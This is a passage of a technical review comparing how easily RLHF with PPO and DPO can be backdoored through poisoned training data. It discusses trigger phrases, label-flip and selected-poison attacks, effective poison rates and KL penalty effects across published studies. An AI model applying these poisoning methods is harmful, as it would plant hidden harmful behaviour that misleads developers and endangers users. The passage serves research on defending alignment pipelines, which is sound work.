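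Poisoning also changes the scale. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models trained on more poison misjudged triggered prompts more confidently, meaning with larger gaps. In the worked example at β = 0.3, widening the gap from 2 to 3 raises the harmful answer from 7% to 69% of responses. This could explain why their backdoor appeared fairly suddenly between 4% and 5% poison even though the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. This can't be checked from the published results, because Rando and Tramèr normalised the gaps before plotting them and don't give the value of the KL coefficient they tuned.

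Implementation details can also change how strong the KL penalty is in practice. Dai and colleagues set β at 0.1 in all three of their training rounds, but from the second round they added a term to the reward model's loss that penalises large scores, which shrinks the scale of the scores. They also trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and gave each half of the KL penalty. Because training then averages the two signals, the effective β on the combined score is 0.05.

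DPO has no separate reward model whose scale could vary. A preference gap of 2 corresponds to a change of 2/β in the log-probability ratio between the two responses, or 20 at β = 0.1. Pathmanathan and colleagues varied β in their DPO poisoning experiments, and the next section covers their results.

### Poisoning two training stages at once

Sanderson and colleagues tested directly how much the starting model matters. They trained Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), first with SFT and then with DPO or PPO, and poisoned either stage or both. The SFT data held 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned a share of these by adding an ordinary sentence to the prompt as the trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. In the preference stage, they put label-flip backdoors with the same trigger in the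 harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples, made the SFT model comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests, while it complied with almost none without the trigger. Either DPO or PPO on unpoisoned comparisons then reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero at every model size. These comparisons contained no triggered prompts, so the formula does not directly explain this result. The policy apparently extended its refusals from ordinary harmful requests to triggered ones.

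With PPO, poisoning the reward model alone also failed, and the attack success rate stayed near zero even with 5% of the comparisons poisoned. The paper labels its grid of PPO success rates as coming from Qwen3 1.7B but elsewhere describes that model as resistant to the whole attack, so the results for Llama 3 8B are better evidence. For Llama 3 8B, a clean reward model scored the responses to triggered and untriggered prompts differently only when Sanderson and colleagues had poisoned both stages.

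When both the SFT and reward model data were poisoned, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. For Llama 3 8B with 5% reward model poison, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals, about 22 examples, clearly separated the two sets of scores, and more SFT poison widened the gap. Qwen3 1.7B showed no effect even with 2% SFT poison and 10% reward model poison. Sanderson and colleagues call this a capacity threshold, but only one model fell below it, so the cause could be something other than size.

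The formula suggests why the combination works. If the reference model already gives harmful answers to 90% of triggered prompts, a reward model that scored both kinds of answer equally would leave that rate unchanged. The attacker only has to stop the reward model from penalising the behaviour. The policy also writes harmful answers from the first step, so exploration is no longer a barrier.

The poisoned comparisons may teach the reward model little about harm by themselves. In one example from Sanderson and colleagues, a user asks for help ambushing a politician and neither response provides any, so flipping the label rewards one evasive remark over another. Their poisoned SFT examples, by contrast, contain detailed harmful answers for the model to copy.

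In the DPO pipeline, by contrast, preference poison worked without SFT poison. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons gave a 92.8% success rate and poisoning 2% gave 100%, while SFT poison of up to 4% followed by clean DPO gave 0%. Poisoning both 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the comparisons also gave 100%. Shifting more of the poison to SFT was less effective, with 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the comparisons giving 60.8%.

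Sanderson and colleagues treat a split attack with 0.5% plus 1% poison as having the same budget as 1.5% in DPO alone, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. If they used all the harmlessness comparisons, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack about 640. In that case, splitting the poison was more efficient than their comparison suggests.

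They trained DPO and PPO differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the algorithms. They ran DPO with full fine-tuning and β = 0.1, and PPO with LoRA adapters and β = 0.3, for one epoch each. They raised the PPO learning rate so that LoRA would match full fine-tuning. A stronger KL penalty should make it harder for a poisoned reward model to install a new backdoor, so poisoning only the reward model, which failed in their experiments, might work at a lower β.

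Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who do not coordinate and use different triggers. In the PPO pipeline, with 1% of the SFT data and 3% of the reward model data poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect on Llama's responses and the reward model trigger had almost none. The strong PPO result therefore seems to need either one attacker with access to both stages or two who agree on a trigger.

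### Does clean training remove the backdoor or hide it?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without removing it. The experiments with two poisoned stages do not establish this, because PPO started from the poisoned SFT model, with no clean preference training in between. In a three-stage experiment that comes closer, they ran SFT, then DPO, then PPO with 5% reward model poison, and used the DPO model as the KL reference for PPO.

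When the SFT data was poisoned and the DPO data was clean, the poisoned reward model did not restore the backdoor in Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. Judging by this attack, clean DPO seems to have removed the backdoor rather than hidden it. When the DPO data was poisoned instead, the backdoor persisted through 7,500 steps of PPO. The attack also succeeded when all three stages were poisoned. A clean stage immediately before reinforcement learning therefore lowers the risk, partly because it gives the KL penalty a safer reference model.

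### Would Rando and Tramèr's attack work from clean SFT data?

Sanderson and colleagues' attack failed when they poisoned only the reward model, which seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's statement that their attack also works with clean SFT data. Rando and Tramèr make that statement in a footnote without numbers, and the runs they report used poisoned SFT data. Both teams used the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and one epoch of PPO. Sanderson and colleagues' reward model attack failed at a 5% poison rate, the same rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared.

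The starting models probably differed in how often they complied with harmful requests. Sanderson and colleagues trained on 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr trained on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, which are only the better of two answers and may be partly harmful. Their SFT model may therefore have produced harmful answers often enough for PPO to reinforce them.

Rando and Tramèr found that poisoned SFT alone did not create a universal backdoor, but the SFT poison may still have affected PPO. They tested their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If SFT poison had raised the probability of a harmful answer on triggered prompts from 0.01% to 5%, greedy decoding would probably still have produced refusals. During PPO, the same change would have produced about 100 harmful answers per epoch instead of 0.2.

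The footnote deserves some weight, since Rando and Tramèr presumably ran the experiment, but it is unclear from the footnote whether the backdoor appeared at the same poison rate or was equally strong. The 5% threshold is best read as the result for an attacker whose poison also reaches the SFT data. An annotator who can only label comparisons might need a higher poison rate, particularly against a model that already refuses reliably.

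Rando and Tramèr's PPO objective, like InstructGPT's, includes a supervised loss on other text to preserve the model's general abilities, and this loss could also affect whether a backdoor carries over. Dai and colleagues had no access to the original pretraining data, so they used their SFT dataset for this loss. If that dataset were poisoned, the loss would keep training the backdoor into the model throughout reinforcement learning, whereas clean data would work against it.

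### How strong is the penalty in practice?

Published values of β vary widely, and the 0.3 that Sanderson and colleagues used is near the top of the range. For Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta set β at 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Meta also rescaled the reward scores to a standard spread before applying the penalty, so a reward gap of 2 in that setup is roughly two standard deviations.

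KL coefficients also vary across research recipes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried ordinary KL penalties with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.15. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 0.001 for PPO on HH-RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The last column of the table gives the reward gap, in each recipe's own units, at which a harmful answer that starts at 0.01% probability becomes as likely as a refusal.

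| Training run | β | Reward gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Dai and colleagues | 0.1, acting as 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 0.001 | 0.01 |

At Meta's settings, a reward model that favoured the harmful answer by a tenth of a standard deviation would eventually make it the more common response. The penalty would therefore do little to stop a backdoor the policy had begun to express. But developers usually stop training before the optimum. Meta ran between 200 and 400 iterations of 512 responses each and used tests on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At such low values of β, the length of the run and the rarity of harmful answers probably matter more than the penalty.

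Evidence from unpoisoned training also suggests that the usual range of β offers little protection against a faulty reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge model at β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies showed similar reward hacking at every setting. This fits earlier work at OpenAI in which the penalty acted much like stopping training early. A backdoor differs from other reward errors in that an attacker plants it deliberately and it affects few prompts, but the penalty is computed the same way for both.

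A developer who monitors the average KL divergence for signs of a backdoor would also probably miss it. Raising a response's probability from 0.0001 to nearly 1 adds about 9.2 to the KL divergence on a prompt containing the trigger. If 0.5% of the training prompts contain the trigger, the average over all prompts rises by only about 0.05.

Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. There is still a reason to keep it with learned reward models. In their experiments on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty beat the comparison answers 52.8% of the time, against 44.2% without one. Dropping the penalty where a learned reward model is still used would raise the poisoning risk, because only exploration and the length of training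 would then limit the backdoor.

### When the reference model moves

The worked example assumes one fixed reference model, but many developers train in several rounds. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, using the SFT model as the reference in the first and the previous round's model in each later one. In the second and third rounds, the KL penalty therefore measured drift from a model that had already moved away from the SFT model.

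Ackermann and colleagues studied a more frequent version called reference resets, in which training replaces the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals while the reward model stays the same. If training converges between resets, the effect on the best policy follows from applying the formula repeatedly. After $k$ phases,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

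If each phase reaches its best policy and that policy becomes the next phase's reference model, k phases with a penalty of β produce the best policy for a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the worked example, the harmful answer starts at a probability of 0.01%. With β = 0.3, it reaches 7% after the first phase and 98% after the second. Even with β = 1, its probability after phases one to five is 0.07%, 0.5%, 4%, 23% and 69%. Each phase also makes the harmful answer more likely to be sampled in the next. At a fixed β, moving the reference model therefore raises the risk from a poisoned reward model.

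Developers who use resets may choose a larger β to compensate. Ackermann and colleagues tried values of 0.2 to 0.5 with resets. On a summarisation task, a run with β = 0.3 and several resets got about the same reward-model score as a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, roughly as the formula predicts. The risk from resets depends on β divided by the number of phases, so a published β alone is not enough to judge it.

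The run with resets also scored much higher than the other run on a separate, stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality and is not covered by the formula. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for one trained with a fixed reference model, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well either way (82.0% and 82.5%).

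Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to training settling in flatter regions, where small changes to the model's weights barely affect its reward. They argue that reward models are more accurate there. This could help against accidental errors, which often reward odd, narrow kinds of text. It may help less against backdoors, because poisoned data trains the reward model to have a consistent preference across many triggered prompts. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could favour regions that are flat but wrong, and they did not test poisoned reward models.

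Unlike resets, Safe RLHF trains a new reward model each round, using responses from the latest policy. The reward gaps from successive rounds add up in the exponent. If the poison persists in every round's data, the backdoor grows as it does with resets. If a later reward model is clean and scores refusals on triggered prompts 2 points higher, it cancels a 2-point gap from an earlier round at the same β. Triggered prompts would rarely appear in later rounds unless someone discovered the trigger, but Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO results suggest that refusals can spread to these prompts even when training includes none of them.

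## Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Sanderson and colleagues found that their DPO runs learned a backdoor from 1.5% poisoned comparisons while their PPO runs resisted 5%, but they used a different β and method of updating the weights for each algorithm. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported a more widely repeated comparison: a backdoor needs at least 4% of the data against PPO-based methods and as little as 0.5% against DPO. This is the AAAI conference version of the DPO study introduced earlier, which covered Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B as well as Mistral 7B.

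The 4% and 0.5% figures describe different attacks. The 4% comes from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned comparisons picked at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues reached 0.5% by using a model trained on the clean data to choose which comparisons to poison. Even the 4% is approximate. Pathmanathan and colleagues also give the PPO requirement as 3–4% and as 4–5%, and Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared at 5% but not at 4% after one epoch of PPO.

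### How the 0.5% attack chose its examples

Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a DPO policy on the unpoisoned harmlessness data. For each pair, they computed what they call the DPO score, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They then planted the backdoor in the pairs with the highest scores, where this policy was most certain.

The reasoning comes from the DPO gradient, which multiplies each pair's influence on the policy by a weight:

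$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

If the implicit reward favours the chosen response by 3, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is about 0.05, so it barely affects training. Swapping the two responses raises the weight to about 0.95. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps should therefore give the attacker the most influence per flip.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy and reference model are identical when DPO starts, so every gap is zero and every weight is 0.5. High-scoring pairs are probably also more useful for training, because they more often contrast a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer and less often pair two evasive answers.

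The attack is hard to carry out. At 0.5%, about 212 pairs are selected, and they could be anywhere in the dataset. An annotator who labelled a random tenth of the data would see about 21 of them. The ranking also depends on the model. Llama 2's highest-scoring pairs had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, and Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker would need a model close to the developer's, trained on similar data. A supplier who releases a whole dataset for a known open-weight model is much more likely to meet these conditions than a crowdworker.

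It is unclear how exact the selection has to be. When Pathmanathan and colleagues took the top-scoring 5% of examples for Mistral and narrowed it to 0.5% with a gradient-based filter, the attack lost about two thirds of its effect after five epochs. When they sampled evenly across topics from a larger high-scoring group, the attack worked about as well as it did with the original selection.

### What 0.5% achieved on each model

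The table gives the Llama 2 7B results after two and five epochs of DPO, with LoRA adapters of rank 8 and β at 0.1. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. The poison score is how much worse a clean reward model rated responses with the trigger than responses without it, so a higher score means a stronger backdoor.

| Poison rate | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Poison score, random | Poison score, selected |
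|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 / 2.30 | 1.79 / 2.28 | 0.35 / 0.34 | −0.08 / 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 / 2.26 | 2.09 / 3.42 | −0.20 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 2.46 |
| 1% | 1.98 / 2.20 | 2.50 / 3.46 | −0.04 / 0.36 | 1.32 / 2.95 |
| 4% | 2.45 / 3.43 | 4.18 / 4.24 | 0.41 / 3.02 | 5.42 / 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 2.93 | 3.98 / 4.32 | 2.12 / 4.26 | 4.93 / 5.80 |

The baseline GPT-4 rating seems to be near 2, since random poisoning at 0.1% gives about that rating. After five epochs, selected poisoning at 0.5% matched random poisoning at 4% on GPT-4's scale (3.42 against 3.43) and came fairly close on the poison score. After two epochs, selected poisoning at 0.5% had barely changed GPT-4's rating. So the 0.5% figure holds for Llama 2, but only with more training than the minimum.

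The same clean reward model, itself built on Llama 2, scored the other two models:

| Poison rate | Mistral 7B, random | Mistral 7B, selected | Gemma 7B, random | Gemma 7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.62 | 0.23 / −0.12 | 2.65 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.08 / 0.58 | 3.59 / 4.57 | −0.40 / 1.80 | 5.33 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 1.63 / 3.01 | 5.69 / 6.22 | 4.72 / 5.25 | 6.01 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 1.57 / 3.57 | 6.65 / 6.85 | 5.90 / 6.27 | 6.11 / 7.23 |

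On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison after five epochs. Selected poisoning at 1% was roughly as effective as random poisoning at 4% on all three models, and more effective on Mistral. These experiments therefore support a fourfold reduction in the poison needed better than an eightfold one.

The score varies as much between models as between attacks. After two epochs with 4% random poison, it was 0.41 for Llama 2, 1.63 for Mistral and 4.72 for Gemma, although all three have about 7 billion parameters and were trained with the same recipe. Someone comparing PPO on Llama 2 with DPO on Gemma could therefore mistake the difference between models for a large difference between algorithms.

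### Random poisoning affects both about equally

Pathmanathan and colleagues write that under random poisoning, DPO "didn't show an additional vulnerability compared to PPO", because both needed roughly 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned. Their abstract omits this result, and people usually cite the comparison without it.

They also ran both algorithms themselves, with 10% random poison and β at 0.1. PPO got one epoch each of reward model training and reinforcement learning, and DPO got two epochs because it learns its reward implicitly. The two policies came out similarly poisoned. Matching the epochs this way is sensible, but 10% is about double the rate at which poisoning starts to work on either algorithm, so a difference in thresholds would probably not show up. The experiment therefore rules out a large gap at high poison rates but provides little evidence about rates of 1% or 2%.

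Dutta and colleagues' comparison at 1% points the same way, with DPO only a few percentage points ahead.

Training length and β both clearly affect how vulnerable DPO is to poisoning. Longer training strengthened the backdoor in most of the runs above, as it did with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied β for Llama 2 at 4% and 5% poison and found that a lower β made the model more vulnerable, because it lets the policy move further from the reference model. A DPO run at β = 0.1 might therefore look more or less vulnerable than a PPO run only because the PPO run penalized that movement more or less strongly.

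### Does choosing the examples help only against DPO?

The strongest argument that DPO is easier to poison is that choosing which comparisons to poison made attacks on DPO more effective but didn't help against PPO. Against PPO, Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the comparisons with the widest gap between the harmless and harmful responses, a method similar to the DPO score, and judged it no better than random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make such attacks less effective.

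This argument has some merit, but the two findings rest on different measurements. Rando and Tramèr judged poison selection by the reward model's test accuracy. Random poisoning already corrupted the reward model at 0.5%, so better selection could add little. Selected poison might still help the backdoor transfer from the reward model to the policy, for instance by making the reward model more confident in its mistakes, but test accuracy would not show this. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the finished policy, where the effect of selection is easier to see.

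Selection did help in at least one attack on PPO. RankPoison, Wang and colleagues' attack that lengthens answers, beat random label flips at the same poison rate. PPO's two stages therefore do not seem to neutralise selection in general, although they may for a jailbreak backdoor.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the same attack with DPO, running RankPoison at 5% on three models trained for three epochs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B's answers grew by 29%, against about 37% in Wang and colleagues' PPO run with the original LLaMA 7B. On HH-RLHF they grew by 108%, against about 31% under PPO. The HH-RLHF comparison is weak evidence because Kusaka and colleagues used the full dataset instead of the harmlessness half, trained for longer and averaged the growth prompt by prompt, which gives more weight to prompts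 that originally got very short answers. The 108% also has a standard error of 36 points. The PKU-SafeRLHF result gives no sign that DPO is much more vulnerable to this attack than PPO.

### What theory predicts

In the idealised account, PPO and DPO share the same optimal policy, so any real difference in how easily they can be poisoned must come from something that account leaves out. Three theoretical studies help identify what that is.

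*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses label flips against a simplified DPO policy, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines the log-odds between two responses. This is roughly like training only a model's last layer. If the implicit reward favours the preferred response by $z$, the honest label pushes the policy towards that response with weight $\sigma(-z)$, while a flipped label pushes it the other way with weight $\sigma(z)$. These weights add up to one, so flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two responses' features, at any point in training.

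A similar identity holds for a reward model that is linear in fixed features. In this simplified setting, the attacker has the same kind of influence over a DPO policy as over the reward model that PPO relies on. For other policies, the size of the shift depends on the policy's current state, so the attacker's influence could differ between the two methods.

The same study derives a minimum number of flips. To make DPO land exactly on a chosen policy, the attacker needs at least

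$$|\mathcal{F}| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean training loss at the attacker's chosen policy, or how hard the honest data pulls away from it. At first sight this contradicts the β experiments, since a smaller β raises the minimum. The bound, however, treats $g^\dagger$ as fixed, and the honest data's pull also contains a factor of β, which largely cancels.

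The effect of lowering β is easier to work out when the dataset is fixed. In the simplified setting, the DPO loss depends on the policy's parameters θ only through $\beta(\theta - \theta_\mu)$, where $\theta_\mu$ are the reference model's parameters. Without any further penalty, cutting β to a tenth moves the trained policy ten times as far from the reference model in the same direction. This amplifies what the policy learned from both the poison and the clean labels. An attacker who wants harmful answers doesn't need to produce one exact policy, so this calculation is the more relevant one, and it agrees with Pathmanathan and colleagues' results.

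Kusaka and colleagues also look for the smallest number of flips that produces a given result, but their framework treats the optimum of RLHF and DPO as identical, so it cannot show which is easier to poison. It does show that published poison rates are not minimums. Their method replaced RankPoison's flips with a smaller set meant to have the same effect, which needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF and 8% to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF. The attack was somewhat weaker on HH-RLHF, where Llama 2 7B's answers, for example, became 87% longer instead of 108%.

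Of the three, only *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares the algorithms directly. The attacker can construct whatever response pairs are most useful, and adds comparisons to a clean dataset until the trained policy comes close to a target policy. In this setup, rewards are linear in fixed features and the policies belong to the same simplified class.

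| Theorem | What it bounds | What makes the bound larger |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Comparisons that suffice against RLHF without a KL penalty | A larger clean dataset, more possible prompts and responses |
| 4.2 | Comparisons that suffice against RLHF with a KL penalty | A larger β, a target further from the reference model, a larger clean dataset |
| 5.1 | Comparisons that suffice against DPO | A larger clean dataset, a target further from what the clean data would teach |
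| 5.2 | Comparisons that DPO attacks cannot do without | A target further from the reference model, a smaller clean dataset |
| 6.1 | Comparisons needed against DPO, as a multiple of those needed against RLHF | A target further from the reference model |

Theorem 6.1 points in the opposite direction to the popular claim. It states that an attack on DPO needs at least $\kappa_1$ times as many added comparisons as an attack on RLHF. For single-turn answers,

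$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\lambda\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 - \xi\,\bar n}{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the parameters of the target policy and the reference model, $\epsilon'$ is the attacker's tolerance, $\omega^\dagger$ is a reward model that would produce the target policy, $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an additional penalty on large parameter changes. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target lies from the reference model, the less susceptible DPO becomes to poisoning relative to RLHF.

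The theorem gives little reassurance in practice because its bound depends heavily on the penalty weight λ, and the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed has no such penalty. With λ at zero, $\kappa_1$ is negative and the theorem allows any outcome. With a penalty and a clean dataset the size of HH-RLHF's harmlessness half, the numerator becomes positive only if λ times the squared distance exceeds about 11,800. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when the target is too close or the dataset too large.

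The penalty also seems to cause the difference between the algorithms. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the reward model's weights ω and DPO's $\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$ play the same role in the same preference loss. Without the penalty, both methods then give the same policy from any dataset, poisoned or clean. Nika and colleagues apply the penalty to ω in one case and to $\theta-\theta_\mu$ in the other. Measured in units of reward, the DPO penalty is $1/\beta^2$ times as strong, or 100 times as strong at β = 0.1. So the theorem mostly compares learning under a strong penalty with learning under a weak one. It also covers attacks that add comparisons, and Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work.

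These studies all skip the stage at which PPO samples its own responses, where a harmful answer can't be rewarded until the policy writes one. DPO avoids this barrier by training directly on the recorded answer. This suggests that DPO should be much easier to poison when the starting model refuses reliably, and only slightly easier when it already complies fairly often. The published comparisons fit this pattern: the gap between the algorithms was wide for Sanderson and colleagues' models, which had trained on thousands of refusals, and small for Dutta and colleagues' models, which often complied even without the trained trigger. The two studies differ in many other ways, so they can't establish this explanation, but it is the most plausible one available.

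### DPO results vary widely between set-ups

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma et al., 2025) tested DPO on 22 models after a clean SFT stage. One attack rewrote the chosen response in 3% of HH-RLHF comparisons to mention an entity (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) and added "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. Attack success was the share of triggered answers that mentioned the entity, minus the same share for a model trained on clean data.

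Averaged over the four entities, success for models with 6 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 66.9 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's success ranged from 4.3 points with Tesla as the entity to 95.9 with Trump. The trigger mattered just as much. With Tesla as the entity, Llama 3 8B scored 5.6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and 96.6 when it was "SUDO". Fu and colleagues note that triggers tend to work better when they fit badly with the surrounding text. A DPO study that used an unobtrusive question and a PPO study that used SUDO could therefore report very different success rates for reasons unrelated to the training algorithm.

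Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%, and the share of answers mentioning the entity grew roughly exponentially. By their fitted curves, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied mentions of Tesla by about 2.6 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and 4.2 for Llama 3 8B. Such smooth growth has no natural threshold, so the poison rate an attack needs depends on what share of mentions researchers count as success.

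In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four other algorithms that learn directly from preference pairs. IPO limits overfitting by using a loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. rDPO corrects for an assumed share of wrong labels. SimPO drops the reference model, and SLiC-HF trains the policy to keep a set margin between the two responses. The attack aimed to make Llama 2 7B less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appeared. The table shows how much lower a public reward model scored the poisoned model's triggered answers than a clean model's.

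| Algorithm | Helpfulness attack | Harmlessness attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 |

IPO resisted the poisoning best, and the other four methods were close together. However, IPO's helpfulness score moved further from the clean model's even without the trigger. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable despite its design, but its average was slightly below DPO's, and there is no particular reason to expect a noise correction to stop a consistent pattern tied to a trigger. SimPO has no reference model to hold the policy back, yet it was no worse than DPO, so the reference term may have done little to limit the damage at these settings. The experiment shows that DPO is typical of its family, but it did not include PPO, so how the family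 compares with reinforcement learning remains open.

Even a large dose of poison can have a limited effect on DPO. In the October 2026 experiment by Wu and colleagues, 10% poison raised the share of answers hostile to AI from 1% to only 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. They adapted Fu and colleagues' pipeline, training publicly available SFT models for one epoch of DPO with LoRA.

The nature of the attack is a more likely explanation for the poor result for Qwen than weak training, since the same run raised the model's helpfulness score from 58.2 to 76.5. The trigger was a subject, AI, instead of a fixed phrase, and the two responses in each poisoned pair gave similar information and differed mainly in attitude. DPO could learn to prefer the hostile response without making hostility common. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, with a fixed trigger and only 3% poison, the success rate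 for the same Qwen model ranged from 1.7 points for Trump to 77.7 for Starbucks.

Wu and colleagues' result also counts against a common explanation that DPO is fragile because it is a form of supervised learning and therefore absorbs whatever is in the data. Their supervised attack with an AI-related trigger, also at 10%, succeeded more than 99% of the time on a sentiment task, although the model only had to output a single label. They ran each configuration once, so the exact figures of 30% and 7% are somewhat uncertain.

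### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would run both algorithms on the same poisoned datasets, including one with randomly chosen poison and one with selected poison. The attacker should have the same knowledge in each case, so if they use a clean copy of the policy to select pairs for DPO, they should use a clean copy of the reward model to select pairs for PPO. The test should measure the finished policy and cover poisoning rates from about 0.5% to 5%, the range in dispute.

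Both algorithms should start from the same SFT model, trained on clean data, and the researchers should report how often that model already complies with triggered requests. If sampling protects PPO, that rate will predict the size of the gap between DPO and PPO. Researchers could test this directly by comparing a starting model that refuses almost everything with one that often complies. Either both runs should use adapters or neither should.

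Setting the same β in PPO and DPO does not always give the same regularization strength, because PPO code often rescales the reward model's scores and DPO has no such step. One solution is to leave the reward scores unscaled. Another is to compare runs that ended with the same KL divergence from the reference model on ordinary prompts, which would also account for PPO runs that stop well before the optimum.

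Comparing the methods at equal epochs is also ambiguous, because PPO spends some of its training on the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues reasonably compared two DPO epochs with one epoch for each PPO stage, but results at several points during training would be more informative, given how much their scores changed between two epochs and five.

The measurements should use the same test prompts and the same judge for both algorithms, with an unpoisoned model from each as a baseline. Several random seeds would help too, because Pathmanathan and colleagues' two judges could disagree about whether 5% poison did more damage than 4%.

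## Would larger reward models and larger language models change the results?

Most comparisons of PPO and DPO so far have used models of about 7 billion parameters, but companies train much larger ones. RLHF also uses two models, the reward model and the policy, and the size of each could affect the results differently.

Experiments that vary model size often change the language model and the reward model together. Sanderson and colleagues scored each policy's answers with a clean reward model built from the same base model as the policy. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy that resisted their attack was therefore scored by the weakest reward model, which may explain part of its apparent resistance. DPO studies can't vary the two sizes separately, because the policy also serves as the reward model.

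### Sizes in the experiments and in production

No poisoning study described so far corrupted a reward model with more than 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found their 7- and 13-billion-parameter reward models about equally easy to corrupt, but write that confirming this would take experiments with larger models. They ran PPO only with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, so their equal thresholds for policies of both sizes don't show how a larger reward model would affect the full pipeline. *Best-of-Venom* used a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

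In 2022, Anthropic was already working with models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT had only 6 billion. The developers of the leading models generally don't publish current figures. One exception is *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes two Nvidia models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their reward model had 72 billion, five to nine times as many as the policies it trained.

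### What size does when nobody attacks

If training pushes a policy hard enough against an imperfect reward model, the policy's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it depends on size. Human labels are expensive, so they treated InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

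$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

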